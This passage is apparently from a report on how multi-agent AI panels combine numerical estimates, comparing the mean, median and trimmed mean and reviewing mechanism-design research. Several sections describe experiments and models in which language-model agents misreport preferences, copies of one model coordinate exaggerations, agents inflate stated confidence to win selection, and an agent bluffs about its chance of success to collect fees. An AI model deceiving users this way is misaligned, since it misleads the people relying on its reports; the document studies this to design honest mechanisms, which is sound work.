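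Passing on the test report would give the other agents a good reason to change their estimates. Telling them who knows what may also help, but the results are mixed. In one of Pappu and colleagues' exercises, each of four agents had private information about a different candidate in a student election. Telling the team which agent knew about which candidate lowered its ranking error from 5.0 to 3.8. A single agent with all the information had an error of 2.6. In the moon exercise, with the expert information divided in the same way, identifying who knew what lowered the error only from 30.1 to 29.4. In an open network, a hostile agent could claim to have decisive evidence, so the others would need a way to check that the evidence is genuine.

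## Agents that want to move the result

An agent that negotiates a price for its user, or argues for its user's share of a budget, wants the aggregate to be as close as possible to a particular value. An attacker, by contrast, may only want the answer to be wrong.

Suppose five agents are setting a number between 0 and 100. Four of them report 40, 45, 50 and 55, and the fifth favours 60. If the fifth reports 60, the mean and the median are both 50. If it reports 100, the mean rises to 58 and the median stays at 50. To raise the mean to 60, the fifth agent would have to report 110, which the scale doesn't allow.

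### When every agent exaggerates

The other agents may exaggerate too, and Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* what happens to the mean when they all do. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent could get a better result by changing only its own report. If the agents all favour different values, at most one of them reports a value between the ends of the scale in equilibrium. In the example, the agents that favour 40 and 45 report 0, those that favour 55 and 60 report 100, and the middle one reports 50. The mean is still 50 because the exaggerations cancel out.

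Exaggerated reports don't always cancel out. If the agents favour 10, 15, 20, 25 and 80, the mean of their honest reports is 30. In equilibrium they report 0, 0, 0, 25 and 100, and the mean is 25. That result is still reasonable, but the reports have lost most of their information. Four of the agents favour values within 15 points of one another, but the reports make the panel's views look extreme.

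Agents can reach such an equilibrium without knowing what the others want. Li and colleagues point out that the agents can take turns revising their reports, each looking only at the others' latest reports.

Exaggeration can do much more damage when agents report once and have to guess what the others favour. Suppose each of five agents assumes that the others' favoured values are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere on the scale. In Li and colleagues' solution, an agent reports 0 if it favours less than 40 and 100 if it favours more than 60. In between, it reports a value five times as far from 50 as the one it favours. If all five are copies of one model and favour 62, they all report 100, so the mean is 100 instead of 62. The same reports would also give a median of 100, but the agents would have no reason to exaggerate under the median.

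### Why the median is strategyproof

The argument for the median assumes that agents have single-peaked preferences. This means that each agent has one favourite value, its peak, and prefers the closer of any two values on the same side of that peak. It may rank values on opposite sides in any order. For example, a buyer's agent might mind an overpayment of 5 more than an underpayment of 20.

With an odd number of agents, the proof takes three steps:

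1. If the agent's peak is the median, the agent already has the result it likes best.
2. If its peak is above the median, it can change the median only by reporting a number below it. That can only lower the median, which takes it further from the peak.
3. If its peak is below the median, the same argument applies in the other direction.

Reporting the peak is therefore at least as good as any other report, whatever the other agents do. *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) describes all the strategyproof rules that treat agents alike and never choose a result that every agent would like less than some alternative. Each rule takes the median of the agents' reports together with some numbers fixed in advance, often called phantom voters. There must be fewer phantoms than agents.

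A developer can use phantoms to make the result more cautious. If five agents report and the developer adds two phantoms at 0, the median of the seven numbers is the second-lowest report. The survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) notes that every rule that picks the report at a fixed place in the ranking is strategyproof. Dietrich and List add that such a rule can be more accurate than the median when the agents have a known bias. For instance, if agents usually overestimate, a developer could use the 40th percentile instead. This helps only if the reports are spread widely enough for some to be near the truth.

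Phantoms also help explain the equilibrium under the mean. When the agents favoured 10, 15, 20, 25 and 80, the result was 25, which is the median of those five values and four phantoms at 20, 40, 60 and 80. Li and colleagues' result implies that this works in general, with the phantoms spaced evenly along the scale. So if every agent exaggerates as well as it can, the mean gives the same result as one of Moulin's median rules gives with honest reports.

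The usual median of an even number of reports is not strategyproof, because it averages the two middle ones. Suppose three agents report 40, 50 and 70, and a fourth wants the result to be 55. If the fourth agent reports 55, the median is 52.5, but if it reports 60, the median is 55. Always taking the lower of the two middle reports prevents this. With two agents, the usual median equals the mean, so each agent has the same reason to exaggerate.

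The proof also fails if preferences have more than one peak. Suppose an agent's user needs 90 to build a bridge and would rather have 0 than 50, which would pay for only half of it. If the others report 0, 0, 50 and 90, an honest report of 90 gives a median of 50. Reporting 0 instead lowers the median to 0, which the user prefers.

Strategyproofness concerns the value an agent favours, which may not be its best estimate of the truth. A seller's agent that believes a house is worth 300,000 but wants 350,000 does best under the median by reporting 350,000. If most of the agents work for sellers, the median will overestimate the house's value, even though no agent has misreported what it wants. Dietrich and List avoid this problem by assuming that each expert wants the group's figure to match the expert's own judgment. That assumption is plausible for a forecaster with no stake in the outcome,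 but much less so for a negotiator. The proof also leaves out anything an agent might gain from the report itself, such as being selected for later work.

Agents may settle on dishonest reports even when honest reporting is each agent's best strategy. Suppose five agents' reports are combined by the median, and all five report 90 although none favours a result above 60. No agent can change the result alone, so none has a reason to switch. Rollmann notes in *Voting over Resource Allocation* that the median has many such equilibria, some of which are worse for everyone. For a single quantity, the mean has only one equilibrium result, and no other result is better for everyone.

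The median also works for agents that report a range. Miller (2026), in *The Limits of Tolerance*, suggests that a developer could ask evaluators which range of answers on a political scale they find acceptable. The combined range would run from the median of the lower ends to the median of the upper ends. For example, ranges of 1 to 6, 2 to 3 and 4 to 5 combine into 2 to 5. This rule is strategyproof under a version of single-peaked preferences for ranges, while averaging the ends is not.

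### Exaggerating up to the trimming edge

With the trimmed mean, an agent can still gain by exaggerating, but only up to a limit. Suppose four agents report 40, 45, 50 and 70, a fifth is trying to bring the result to 60, and the rule drops the lowest and highest reports. If the fifth agent honestly reports 60, the result is (45 + 50 + 60)/3, or 51.7. If it reports 70, the result is 55, which is closer to its target. Reporting more than 70 also gives 55, because the rule then drops that report and keeps the other agent's 70.

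In general, if the rule drops k reports from each end, an agent's report counts at its stated value only if it lies between the kth lowest and the kth highest of the other reports. The table shows this for the fifth agent.

| Rule | Range in which its report counts | Effect of raising its report by 1 | Result if honest | Best result it can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 to 100 | 0.2 | 53 | 60 |
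| Trimmed mean, one off each end | 40 to 70 | 0.33 | 51.7 | 55 |
| Median | 45 to 50 | 1 | 50 | 50 |

Under the mean, the agent has to exaggerate to get the result it wants, because each point it adds to its report moves the result by only a fifth of a point. The trimmed mean moves more per point, but over a narrower range. The median moves one for one with the agent's report within its range, so the agent can get its preferred result by reporting it if that result lies in the range. Otherwise, the closest it can get is the nearest end of the range, and exaggerating doesn't help.

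According to Li and colleagues, people often trim the mean when the stakes are high, as in figure skating judging. They leave the equilibria of the trimmed mean to future work. The example shows that trimming limits the agent's influence most when the other reports are close together, because the agent can then move its report only a short way before it is trimmed.

### Copies with a common aim

Copies of one model may favour the same value and exaggerate in the same way without communicating. Suppose two copies favour 60 and the other three agents report 40, 45 and 50. If the copies report honestly, the trimmed mean, which drops one report from each end, is again 51.7. Neither copy gains by exaggerating alone, because the trimmed mean drops its report and keeps the other copy's 60. If both report 85, the trimmed mean drops only one of them and rises to 60, the value they favour.

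The median stays at 50 whatever number above 50 the copies report. Larger coalitions also cannot move the median to the benefit of all their members. To raise it, at least one member must switch from a report at or below the median to one above it. If that member was reporting its peak, the higher result is worse for it. The same argument applies to lowering the median. The survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* credits Moulin with the general result that, for single-peaked preferences, any rule that is strategyproof for individuals is also strategyproof for groups.

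But copies that make up a majority can set the median without lying. If five of nine agents favour 80 and the other four report 50, honest reports put the median at 80. The mean would be 66.7 with honest reports and 77.8 if the five reported 100, so here the copies get closer to 80 by being honest under the median than by exaggerating under the mean. A minority of copies also influences the median through its honest reports, even though lying would add nothing. Even with a strategyproof rule, it therefore still matters to limit how many agents share a base model or work for the same user.

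The protection against coalitions holds only for a single quantity. Suppose three agents negotiate three terms of a contract, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Each agent wants 100 on a different term and 0 on the other two. If they report honestly, the median for every term is 0. If they all report 33 for every term, the medians become 33, and each agent's loss, measured as the sum of squared distances from the values it wants, falls from 10,000 to about 6,670. The coordinated misreport is a sensible compromise that the agents could not reach by reporting honestly under the median.

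### When the quantities are linked

Dietrich and List prove that manipulation becomes much harder to prevent when agents judge several quantities that constrain one another. They call a rule manipulable if an agent can misreport its judgments to move the group's figure for some quantity closer to the one the agent actually believes.

A non-manipulable rule must meet two conditions. First, the group's figure for each quantity can depend only on the reports about that quantity. Second, if an agent changes its report to match the group's figure, that figure must not change. The mean fails the second condition. If half the agents report 10 and half report 20, the mean is 15, but it rises if one of the agents at 10 switches to 15. A separate median for each quantity meets both conditions.

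The difficulty is that separate medians can contradict one another, as they do in Dietrich and List's GDP example.

| | GDP per worker (thousand euros) | Workers (million) | GDP (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 |

The medians for productivity and employment imply a GDP of 2,756 billion, while the median for GDP is 2,900 billion. A developer could make the figures consistent by ignoring the GDP estimates and multiplying the other two medians, but Expert 1 could then manipulate the GDP figure. By reporting 27.36 million workers instead of 25 million, Expert 1 would raise the median for employment to 27.36 million and the calculated GDP to 2,900 billion, the figure that Expert 1 believes. The median for employment would then be even further from Expert 1's own estimate,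 but that matters little to an agent whose user cares about GDP.

Dietrich and List prove that no rule can avoid this problem completely. When three or more quantities are linked in this way, every non-manipulable rule must do at least one of the following:

- reject some sets of reports, even though each report is consistent;
- return figures that contradict one another;
- give some agents more influence than others;
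- favour one set of estimates over another when the agents split between the two.

The same problem affects probabilities that must add up to 1. Because Metaculus rescales its medians, the final figure for one option depends on the reports about all of them. An agent may be able to raise one option's final probability by lowering its report for another.

If a decision depends on only one of the linked quantities, a developer can ask for that quantity alone and take the median. This keeps the rule strategyproof but loses any accuracy the panel would have gained by estimating the parts separately.

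### Learning from people with a stake

The same conflict arises when developers train a model on human feedback. Human labellers compare pairs of outputs, and the developers infer each labeller's values from their choices. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) warns that labellers may misreport their preferences to influence the model. It recommends thinking of ratings as votes, and notes that the median is strategyproof if labellers only want to bring the result closer to their true ratings.

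Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show how a labeller can exploit a method that adds up everyone's preferences. In one of their examples, put in everyday terms, one labeller cares only about accuracy and the other only about brevity. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, and answer B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on brevity. With honest feedback, A wins by 1 to 0.75. If the first labeller pretends to dislike brevity as much as the second likes it, brevity cancels out and B wins by 0.75 to 0.5. In the worst case, a single strategic labeller can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

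They also prove that, without further assumptions, a fully strategyproof method with k labellers can deliver as little as 1/k of the best achievable average benefit. To get around this, they assume that the trained model's average score on each quality can be set independently of the others. Taking a separate median for each quality can then work.

The proposed method has four steps:

1. Estimate from each labeller's comparisons how much weight that person gives to each quality.
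2. Work out a margin of error around each estimate.
3. Find all the medians that are possible within those margins.
4. Choose the model behaviour that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

This method is only approximately strategyproof. It takes the median of estimated preferences, and errors in the estimates can change which labeller is in the middle, so a labeller may occasionally gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the possible gain is at most proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of qualities and n is the number of comparisons per labeller. Four times as many comparisons would roughly halve this limit. The limit is higher when a labeller's comparisons barely test some of the behaviours the model could learn, because the labeller has more room to mislead about those behaviours.

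### Do models exploit the rule?

An opportunity to manipulate a result matters only if agents notice it and use it. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) designed a test of this for voting in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*. The test has 600 elections, each with five voters and three to five candidates. The model receives its own preferences, the other four ballots and the voting rule. A program checks every ballot the model could cast to determine whether misreporting its preferences would get it a better result, which is true in exactly half of the elections. The prompt asks the model to vote sincerely, to get the best result it can, to remember the value of honesty, or to act as an expert on voting.

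The paper contains no results from language models yet. It reports how often a randomly chosen ballot would improve the result for a voter in elections where a misreport can do so. The rate is 30 percent under instant-runoff voting, 27 percent under plurality, 22 percent under Copeland's rule, which compares candidates in pairs, 19 percent under approval voting and 13 percent under the Borda count, which awards points by rank. A model would have to beat these rates to show any skill at manipulation. The rates do not show which rules models will exploit most, and none of the five rules combines numerical estimates.

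In a matching market, agents rank the partners they want and a rule pairs them up. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had five agents submit rankings of five possible partners, such as companies or schools. The agents ran on GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash and knew everyone's preferences, which makes manipulation easier. The researchers ran each combination of rule, setting and preferences 100 times.

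| Rule | Strategyproof? | How often agents reported truthfully |
|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship: agents choose in random order | Yes | 99–100% |
| Deferred acceptance: offers stay provisional until the end | Yes | 95% on average in two sets of preferences |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | 87% on average in the same two sets |
| Top trading cycles: agents trade their priorities | Yes | Mostly 70–90% for Gemini |
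| Boston: each acceptance is final at once | No | Much lower than under the other rules |

The agents often lied when lying could help them, but were mostly truthful otherwise. Under the Boston rule, an agent that lists a popular partner first and is rejected may find its second choice already taken, so it can do better by listing a safer choice first. Agents that misreported under this rule often ended up with better partners than they would have had if everyone had been honest. Under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, misreports often backfired.

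In an earlier experiment with the same two sets of preferences, people told the truth less often, about 55 percent of the time under deferred acceptance and 70 percent under the adjusted version. The models therefore followed theory more closely, telling the truth more often under the strategyproof rule. Top trading cycles is an exception. It is strategyproof, but Gemini misreported more under it than under the adjusted version, which is not. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that models may misunderstand complicated rules or reason too strategically about them.

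Some agents named the rule and the best strategy for it in their reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither. Their training data probably covered these rules. The median and the mean are textbook examples, so an agent that can identify the rule may well be able to exploit it. A custom rule with unfamiliar weights might produce more mistakes in both directions.

A strategyproof rule does not guarantee exact reports either. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), two small Llama models each took part in the same strategyproof auction 30 times. Llama 4 Scout bid its true value of 90 every time. Llama 3.1 8B bid 90 once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100 and averaged about 89. These errors look like noise, because misreporting could not have helped the model. In an early run, the scoring program extracted the wrong number from Llama 4 Scout's answers, which made that model seem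 less truthful.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) studies a situation closer to numerical estimates. In its 39,569 trials with eight models, an adviser knows a number and sends a message to a receiver, who then acts on it. The adviser wants the action to be higher than the true number by a fixed amount. Without further guidance, the models reported the true number plus that amount. A receiver who knows the amount can subtract it to recover the true number.

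In the example with five agents, an agent that behaves this way would report 60 under both the mean and the median. Models may therefore exaggerate less under the mean than theory predicts. But the adviser in these trials did not have to outweigh other reports, because it was the only one, so the result may not carry over to a panel.

No published experiment seems to have compared what language-model agents report when told that their numbers will be averaged with what they report when told that the median will be used. The nearest equivalent, *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021), had people divide a fixed budget among projects under the mean and under a median adjusted to fit the budget. When it was easy to see that extreme proposals were best under the mean, people made them, as theory predicts. The results for the adjusted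 median were mixed.

A similar test with models would be cheap to run. In a panel of five, raising an agent's favoured value by 1 should in theory raise its report by 5 if it is told the panel uses the mean, until the report reaches the end of the scale, and by 1 if it is told the panel uses the median. A third group of agents, not told the rule, would show how much they exaggerate anyway.

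## Agents that are chosen or paid by what they report

The median is strategyproof when an agent's reward depends only on the aggregate, but developers often reward an agent for its own report. They may pay agents whose numbers are close to the panel's, or give more work to those that sound most confident. An agent can then earn a reward without changing the aggregate, so the argument for honesty under the median no longer applies.

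### Labellers who want to supply the median

*Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) analyses labellers who help train a language model over many rounds. In each round, they see pairs of answers and estimate the probability that customers will prefer the first answer in each pair. The system combines the estimates, and customers later show which answer they prefer. Each labeller wants as much weight as possible in the combined estimate. The median gives all the weight to the labeller with the middle report.

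Suppose a labeller puts the probability at 0.9 but expects the other reports to centre on 0.6. A report of 0.9 will almost never be the median, but 0.6 has a good chance. The others can reason the same way, so the reports move towards the expected middle. Once everyone reports the same number, nobody gains by changing their report, because a single different report cannot be the median in a group of three or more. Hao and Duan conclude that the labellers can settle on any number between 0 and 1, including one that none of them believes.

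If the labellers settle on 0.5, the squared error is 0.25 on every question, even if every labeller knows the answer. If they settle on 0.9 and customers prefer the first answer only half the time, the squared error averages 0.41. Hao and Duan prove that the total error of either the median or the mean can exceed the best labeller's by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Their proof for the median uses a case in which one labeller is always right and the median is always badly wrong. Honest reports could also produce that case, so the proof does not show how much error the crowding adds.

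Their remedy is a weighted mean that updates each labeller's weight after every round:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

A labeller who believes the probability is q minimises their expected squared error by reporting q, so honest reporting earns the most weight. With five labellers and 100 rounds, the recommended α is about 0.12. A labeller with an average squared error of 0.1 ends up with about twelve times the weight of one with 0.3. The guarantee is weak over 100 rounds because it allows the system's error to exceed the best labeller's by 0.27 per round, while always answering 0.5 would give a squared error of at most 0.25. Over 10,000 rounds, the allowed excess falls to 0.027 per round.

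Like Wang's learned weights, this method requires known outcomes. The proof also measures a labeller's influence by its own weight, but the labeller's effect on the aggregate depends on its share of the total weight. That share depends partly on how well the others do, so an honest report is only approximately the best one for maximizing it.

### Paying agents to agree

A similar problem arises when an agent earns more the closer its report is to the median. The agent does best by reporting its guess of the other agents' median, so its own estimate is useful only for predicting what they will report.

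Suppose a large panel scores essays, and each agent is rewarded for reporting a score close to the others' median. All the agents have been told that essays average 50 with a standard deviation of 20, and each agent's impression of an essay has an error with the same standard deviation. An agent whose impression is 90 should weight that impression and the average equally, so its honest estimate is 70. If the true quality is 70, the others' impressions will centre on 70, but their honest estimates will be halfway between their impressions and 50. Their median should therefore be about 60, so the agent does best to report 60. If the others adjust their reports in the same way, their median will be about 55, and the agent should report 55 instead.

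| What each agent reports | Report of the agent with an impression of 90 | Standard deviation of the reports on one essay | Typical error of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its honest estimate | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| Its guess of the median of honest estimates | 60 | 5 | 15 |
| Its guess of the median of those guesses | 55 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| The end of this process | 50 | 0 | 20 |

With each step, the panel agrees more and becomes less accurate. A developer who knew how many steps the agents had taken could rescale the reports to restore their original spread, but this no longer works at the end, when every essay gets 50.

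Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, prove a general version of this result for two people who are paid more the closer their answers are. Such payments can elicit what both people know and know that the other knows, but not what only one of them knows. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) gives the example of someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture but answers "lynx", because the other person probably won't know the exact species.

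Waggoner and Chen show that this kind of reasoning leads the two people to the answer that common knowledge supports when they are asked for a mean. If they are asked for a median, it can lead both to report the wrong one of two outcomes, even when both are almost certain of the right one.

Pass/fail verdicts can drift too. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) considers agents that earn a reward when their verdict matches another agent's. Suppose the pass mark is slightly above the average quality. An agent that rates an essay just above the mark should expect the other agent to rate it below, so voting fail is more likely to earn the reward. This raises the effective mark, so the next group of borderline essays fails as well, and eventually every essay fails. A pass mark exactly at the average avoids this, but any small error in the mark starts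 the drift.

Another scheme subtracts the agreement that two agents would show on unrelated tasks, which makes blind agreement unprofitable. But Frongillo and colleagues find that, in many cases, this leaves only one stable pass mark, which the developer cannot choose.

*Peer Truth Serum* (2017) proves that paying agents for agreement makes honesty their best strategy if each agent thinks its peers most likely observed the same thing it did. Copies of one model may come close to meeting this condition, since each can expect the others to read the evidence as it does. But they are also likely to share errors, so their agreement is a weak sign of accuracy even when they report honestly. Evaluator networks such as Proof of Quality, which pay for closeness to the aggregate, would need to test whether their agents meet the condition.

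### Confidence that wins a place

Many multi-agent systems use only the contributions that agents are most confident about. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects the confidence that agents report. For each of 200 web-search queries, six agents (two each on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) proposed documents and gave a probability that their proposal was relevant. The system selected the two most confident agents.

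The researchers then fixed each agent's proposal, evidence and initial confidence, and asked the same model to state its confidence again under different payoff rules, so better answers or new evidence could not explain any changes. The last column covers agents whose initial confidence was too low to win a place.

| Payoff rule in the prompt | Change in confidence compared with neutral | Agents that crossed the cutoff |
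|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0% |
| Reward for selection | +0.218 | 95.8% |
| Reward for selection plus an accuracy score | +0.070 | 51.6% |

The agents' reports changed when they were asked again, even without a reward. Under the neutral prompt, the reports differed from the initial confidence by 0.185 on average, though no agent crossed the cutoff. Comparing against the neutral reports removes this effect from the 0.218.

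Only two of the six agents could win places, so those that crossed the original cutoff cannot all have won one. If nearly every agent inflates its report, the ranking mostly loses information. In a separate simulation, a program picked the most profitable report for each agent. The resulting document ranking scored 0.274 for quality on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.453 when the ranking was based on the agents' initial confidence.

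### Why an accuracy score is not enough

The accuracy score in the third condition is a proper scoring rule, so an agent gets its highest expected score by reporting the probability it believes. Many plausible scores lack this property. For example, a score of 1 minus the distance between the report and the outcome can reward exaggeration. If an agent believes a proposal has a 0.6 chance of being relevant, its expected score is 0.52 for reporting 0.6 and 0.6 for reporting 1.

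Zhou and colleagues used the Brier score, turned round so that higher is better. For a report r and an outcome y of 0 or 1, the score is 1 − (r − y)². If the agent believes the probability is q, its expected score is

1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when r equals q. Overstating the probability by d lowers the expected score by d², so an agent that believes the probability is 0.6 expects a score of 0.76 if it reports 0.6 and 0.75 if it reports 0.7.

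A place among the selected agents is worth a fixed amount, however narrowly the agent wins it. If the place is worth b and the score has a weight of η, overstating by d to win the place pays whenever

b > η × d²

When b and η both equal 1, as in the paper's web-search tests, an agent gains from any overstatement of less than 1 that secures it a place. Even if the score is made a hundred times as large, an agent within 0.1 of the cutoff still gains by overstating. A larger score therefore reduces overstatement but cannot remove it for agents just below the cutoff.

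So the 51.6 percent also partly reflects how small the score was. Agents that knew the cutoff and maximised their payoffs perfectly would have crossed it every time. Under the same rule, the share that inflated past the cutoff rose to 75.3 percent when the models had a tool that listed the expected payoff of each permitted report.

### Cancelling the value of selection

Zhou and colleagues compare two mechanisms that deal with the selection reward directly. Compensated Proper Scoring, which follows work by Craig Boutilier in 2011, has three steps:

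1. The platform selects the agents with the highest reports.
2. It charges each selected agent exactly what selection is worth to that agent.
3. It checks a random sample of all the proposals, including rejected ones, and pays the Brier score on those it checks. If it checks 30 percent, it divides each payment by 0.3, which keeps the expected payment the same.

The charge cancels the reward for selection, so an agent is left with only its accuracy score and does best by reporting honestly. The paper's own mechanism, Audited Pivot Scoring, keeps these steps. It also charges each selected agent for the value that the other agents lose because it took a place, and credits the agent if a check finds its proposal relevant.

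Suppose one place is available, agent A believes its proposal has a 0.5 chance of being relevant, and agent B reports 0.6. If A reports 0.61, it gets the place. Under Compensated Proper Scoring, A loses 0.11², or about 0.012, by overstating. Under Audited Pivot Scoring, A is also charged 0.6 for displacing B and expects a credit of 0.5, so its total loss is about 0.112. Honesty is best under both mechanisms, but a small overstatement that changes who is selected leads to a much larger loss under the second.

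The table shows how the models behaved with the payoff tool.

| Mechanism | Average distance from initial confidence | Crossed the cutoff | Same agents selected in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score without compensation | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
| Compensated Proper Scoring | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Audited Pivot Scoring | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Both mechanisms nearly eliminated the inflation, and the simpler one preserved the original selection more often. Audited Pivot Scoring had its main advantage when a program chose the reports from slightly inaccurate payoff estimates. Errors in those estimates changed the selection in 11.2 percent of cases under Audited Pivot Scoring, compared with 18.6 percent under Compensated Proper Scoring.

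However, the tool calculated payoffs from the agent's initial confidence, so the models mostly had to find the largest number in a table. Zhou and colleagues did not test either mechanism without the tool, so their results don't show whether a model would be honest after only reading the rules.

The platform also needs an accurate figure for what selection is worth to each agent. In simulations where this figure was off by 5 percent, the share of selections that stayed the same fell from 100 percent to about 15 percent under Compensated Proper Scoring and 46.5 percent under Audited Pivot Scoring. An agent that values selection for reasons the platform cannot observe would cause the same problem.

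Checking fewer proposals saves money but makes the payments more erratic. At a checking rate of 10 percent, more than half of the rounds included no check at all, and the variance of the payments was 15 to 30 times as high as with full checking. Some panels also estimate things that have no later outcome to check against, such as an essay's score.

### An agent that knows it will probably fail

In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) told a language-model agent its true chance of success, so an inflated report could not be an honest mistake. Their game has two rounds. In each, the agent's chance of success is 0.85 if the task is easy and 0.15 if it is hard. The agent reports one of these numbers to a user, who either delegates the task or does it personally. The agent earns a fee whenever the user delegates, even if the agent fails.

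The user is a program that updates its beliefs about the agent's honesty and ability using Bayes' rule. The program learns whether the agent succeeded only if it delegated the task, and what it learns in the first round affects whether it delegates in the second. The researchers collected about 4,000 first-round reports from the model gpt-oss-120b, varying the user's initial beliefs and how much the first fee counted relative to the second. The model claimed a 0.85 chance of success on 56 percent of the hard tasks and 98 percent of the easy ones.

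Complete honesty cannot be an equilibrium in this game. If the user believed every report, it would blame a failure on bad luck, so the agent would lose nothing by bluffing. If the agent's reputation can survive a failure, the equilibrium is to bluff on every hard task. Otherwise, the agent loses the second fee when a bluff fails. If the first fee has weight w, a bluff gains w and loses 0.85 × (1 − w) on average, so bluffing on every hard task is worthwhile only if w is above about 0.46. Below that, the agent should bluff on only some hard tasks.

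| Reputation | Rate of bluffing on hard tasks | w = 0.05 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.45 | w = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | Equilibrium | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Secure | Model | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% |
| Fragile | Equilibrium | 57% | 57% | 57% | 100% |
| Fragile | Model | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% |

When its reputation was secure, the model bluffed much less than the equilibrium predicts. Arghal and colleagues highlight an average bluffing rate of 71.6 percent, compared with a predicted 100 percent, but this covers only the last column. The average over all four columns with a secure reputation is 63 percent.

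The averages in the fragile case match closely partly by coincidence. Across different initial beliefs, the predicted rates below the threshold range from 14 to 93 percent, while the model's rates stay between 52 and 62 percent. The model bluffed more once w passed the threshold, but it also did so when its reputation was secure, where theory predicts no change.

The model also stated the payoffs it expected from each report. When these favoured one report, it chose that report 95 percent of the time. But in situations where the user was certain to delegate after a high report, it estimated the chance at only 68 percent. It also undervalued the second fee when its reputation was secure. Its restraint therefore seems to come from misjudging the user rather than from reluctance to bluff. However, it stated the payoffs in the same answer as its choice, so it may have fitted one to the other.

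In a further test, the same model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and estimated its chance of being right. Inside the game, its average confidence rose from 0.82 to 0.86 and its accuracy fell from 73 to 67 percent. The gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, but nearly two thirds of the increase came from the fall in accuracy, which is unexplained. The model's confidence also became less informative. On average, it was 0.285 higher for right answers than for wrong ones outside the game, but only 0.139 higher inside it. Subtracting a constant from every report could correct the average but would not restore this difference.

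The prompts in both experiments stated the payoffs, and Arghal and colleagues also told the model that it was a strategic agent. The bluffing rate on hard tasks ranged from 56 to 86 percent across five versions of their prompt. The results do not show how often agents would discover or pursue such a reward if the prompt did not mention it.

Neither experiment combined numerical estimates with a median. If agents on a panel also bluffed, the effect on the median would depend on whether most of them bluffed on the same task. Suppose nine agents face a hard task, and each independently has a 56 percent probability of claiming a 0.85 chance of success. The median is then 0.85 about 64 percent of the time, so the panel overstates its chances more often than a single agent does. If each agent bluffs 40 percent of the time instead, the median is 0.85 only 27 percent of the time. Copies of one model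 with the same payoffs may well bluff on the same tasks, and the median would then be little better or worse than one agent's report.
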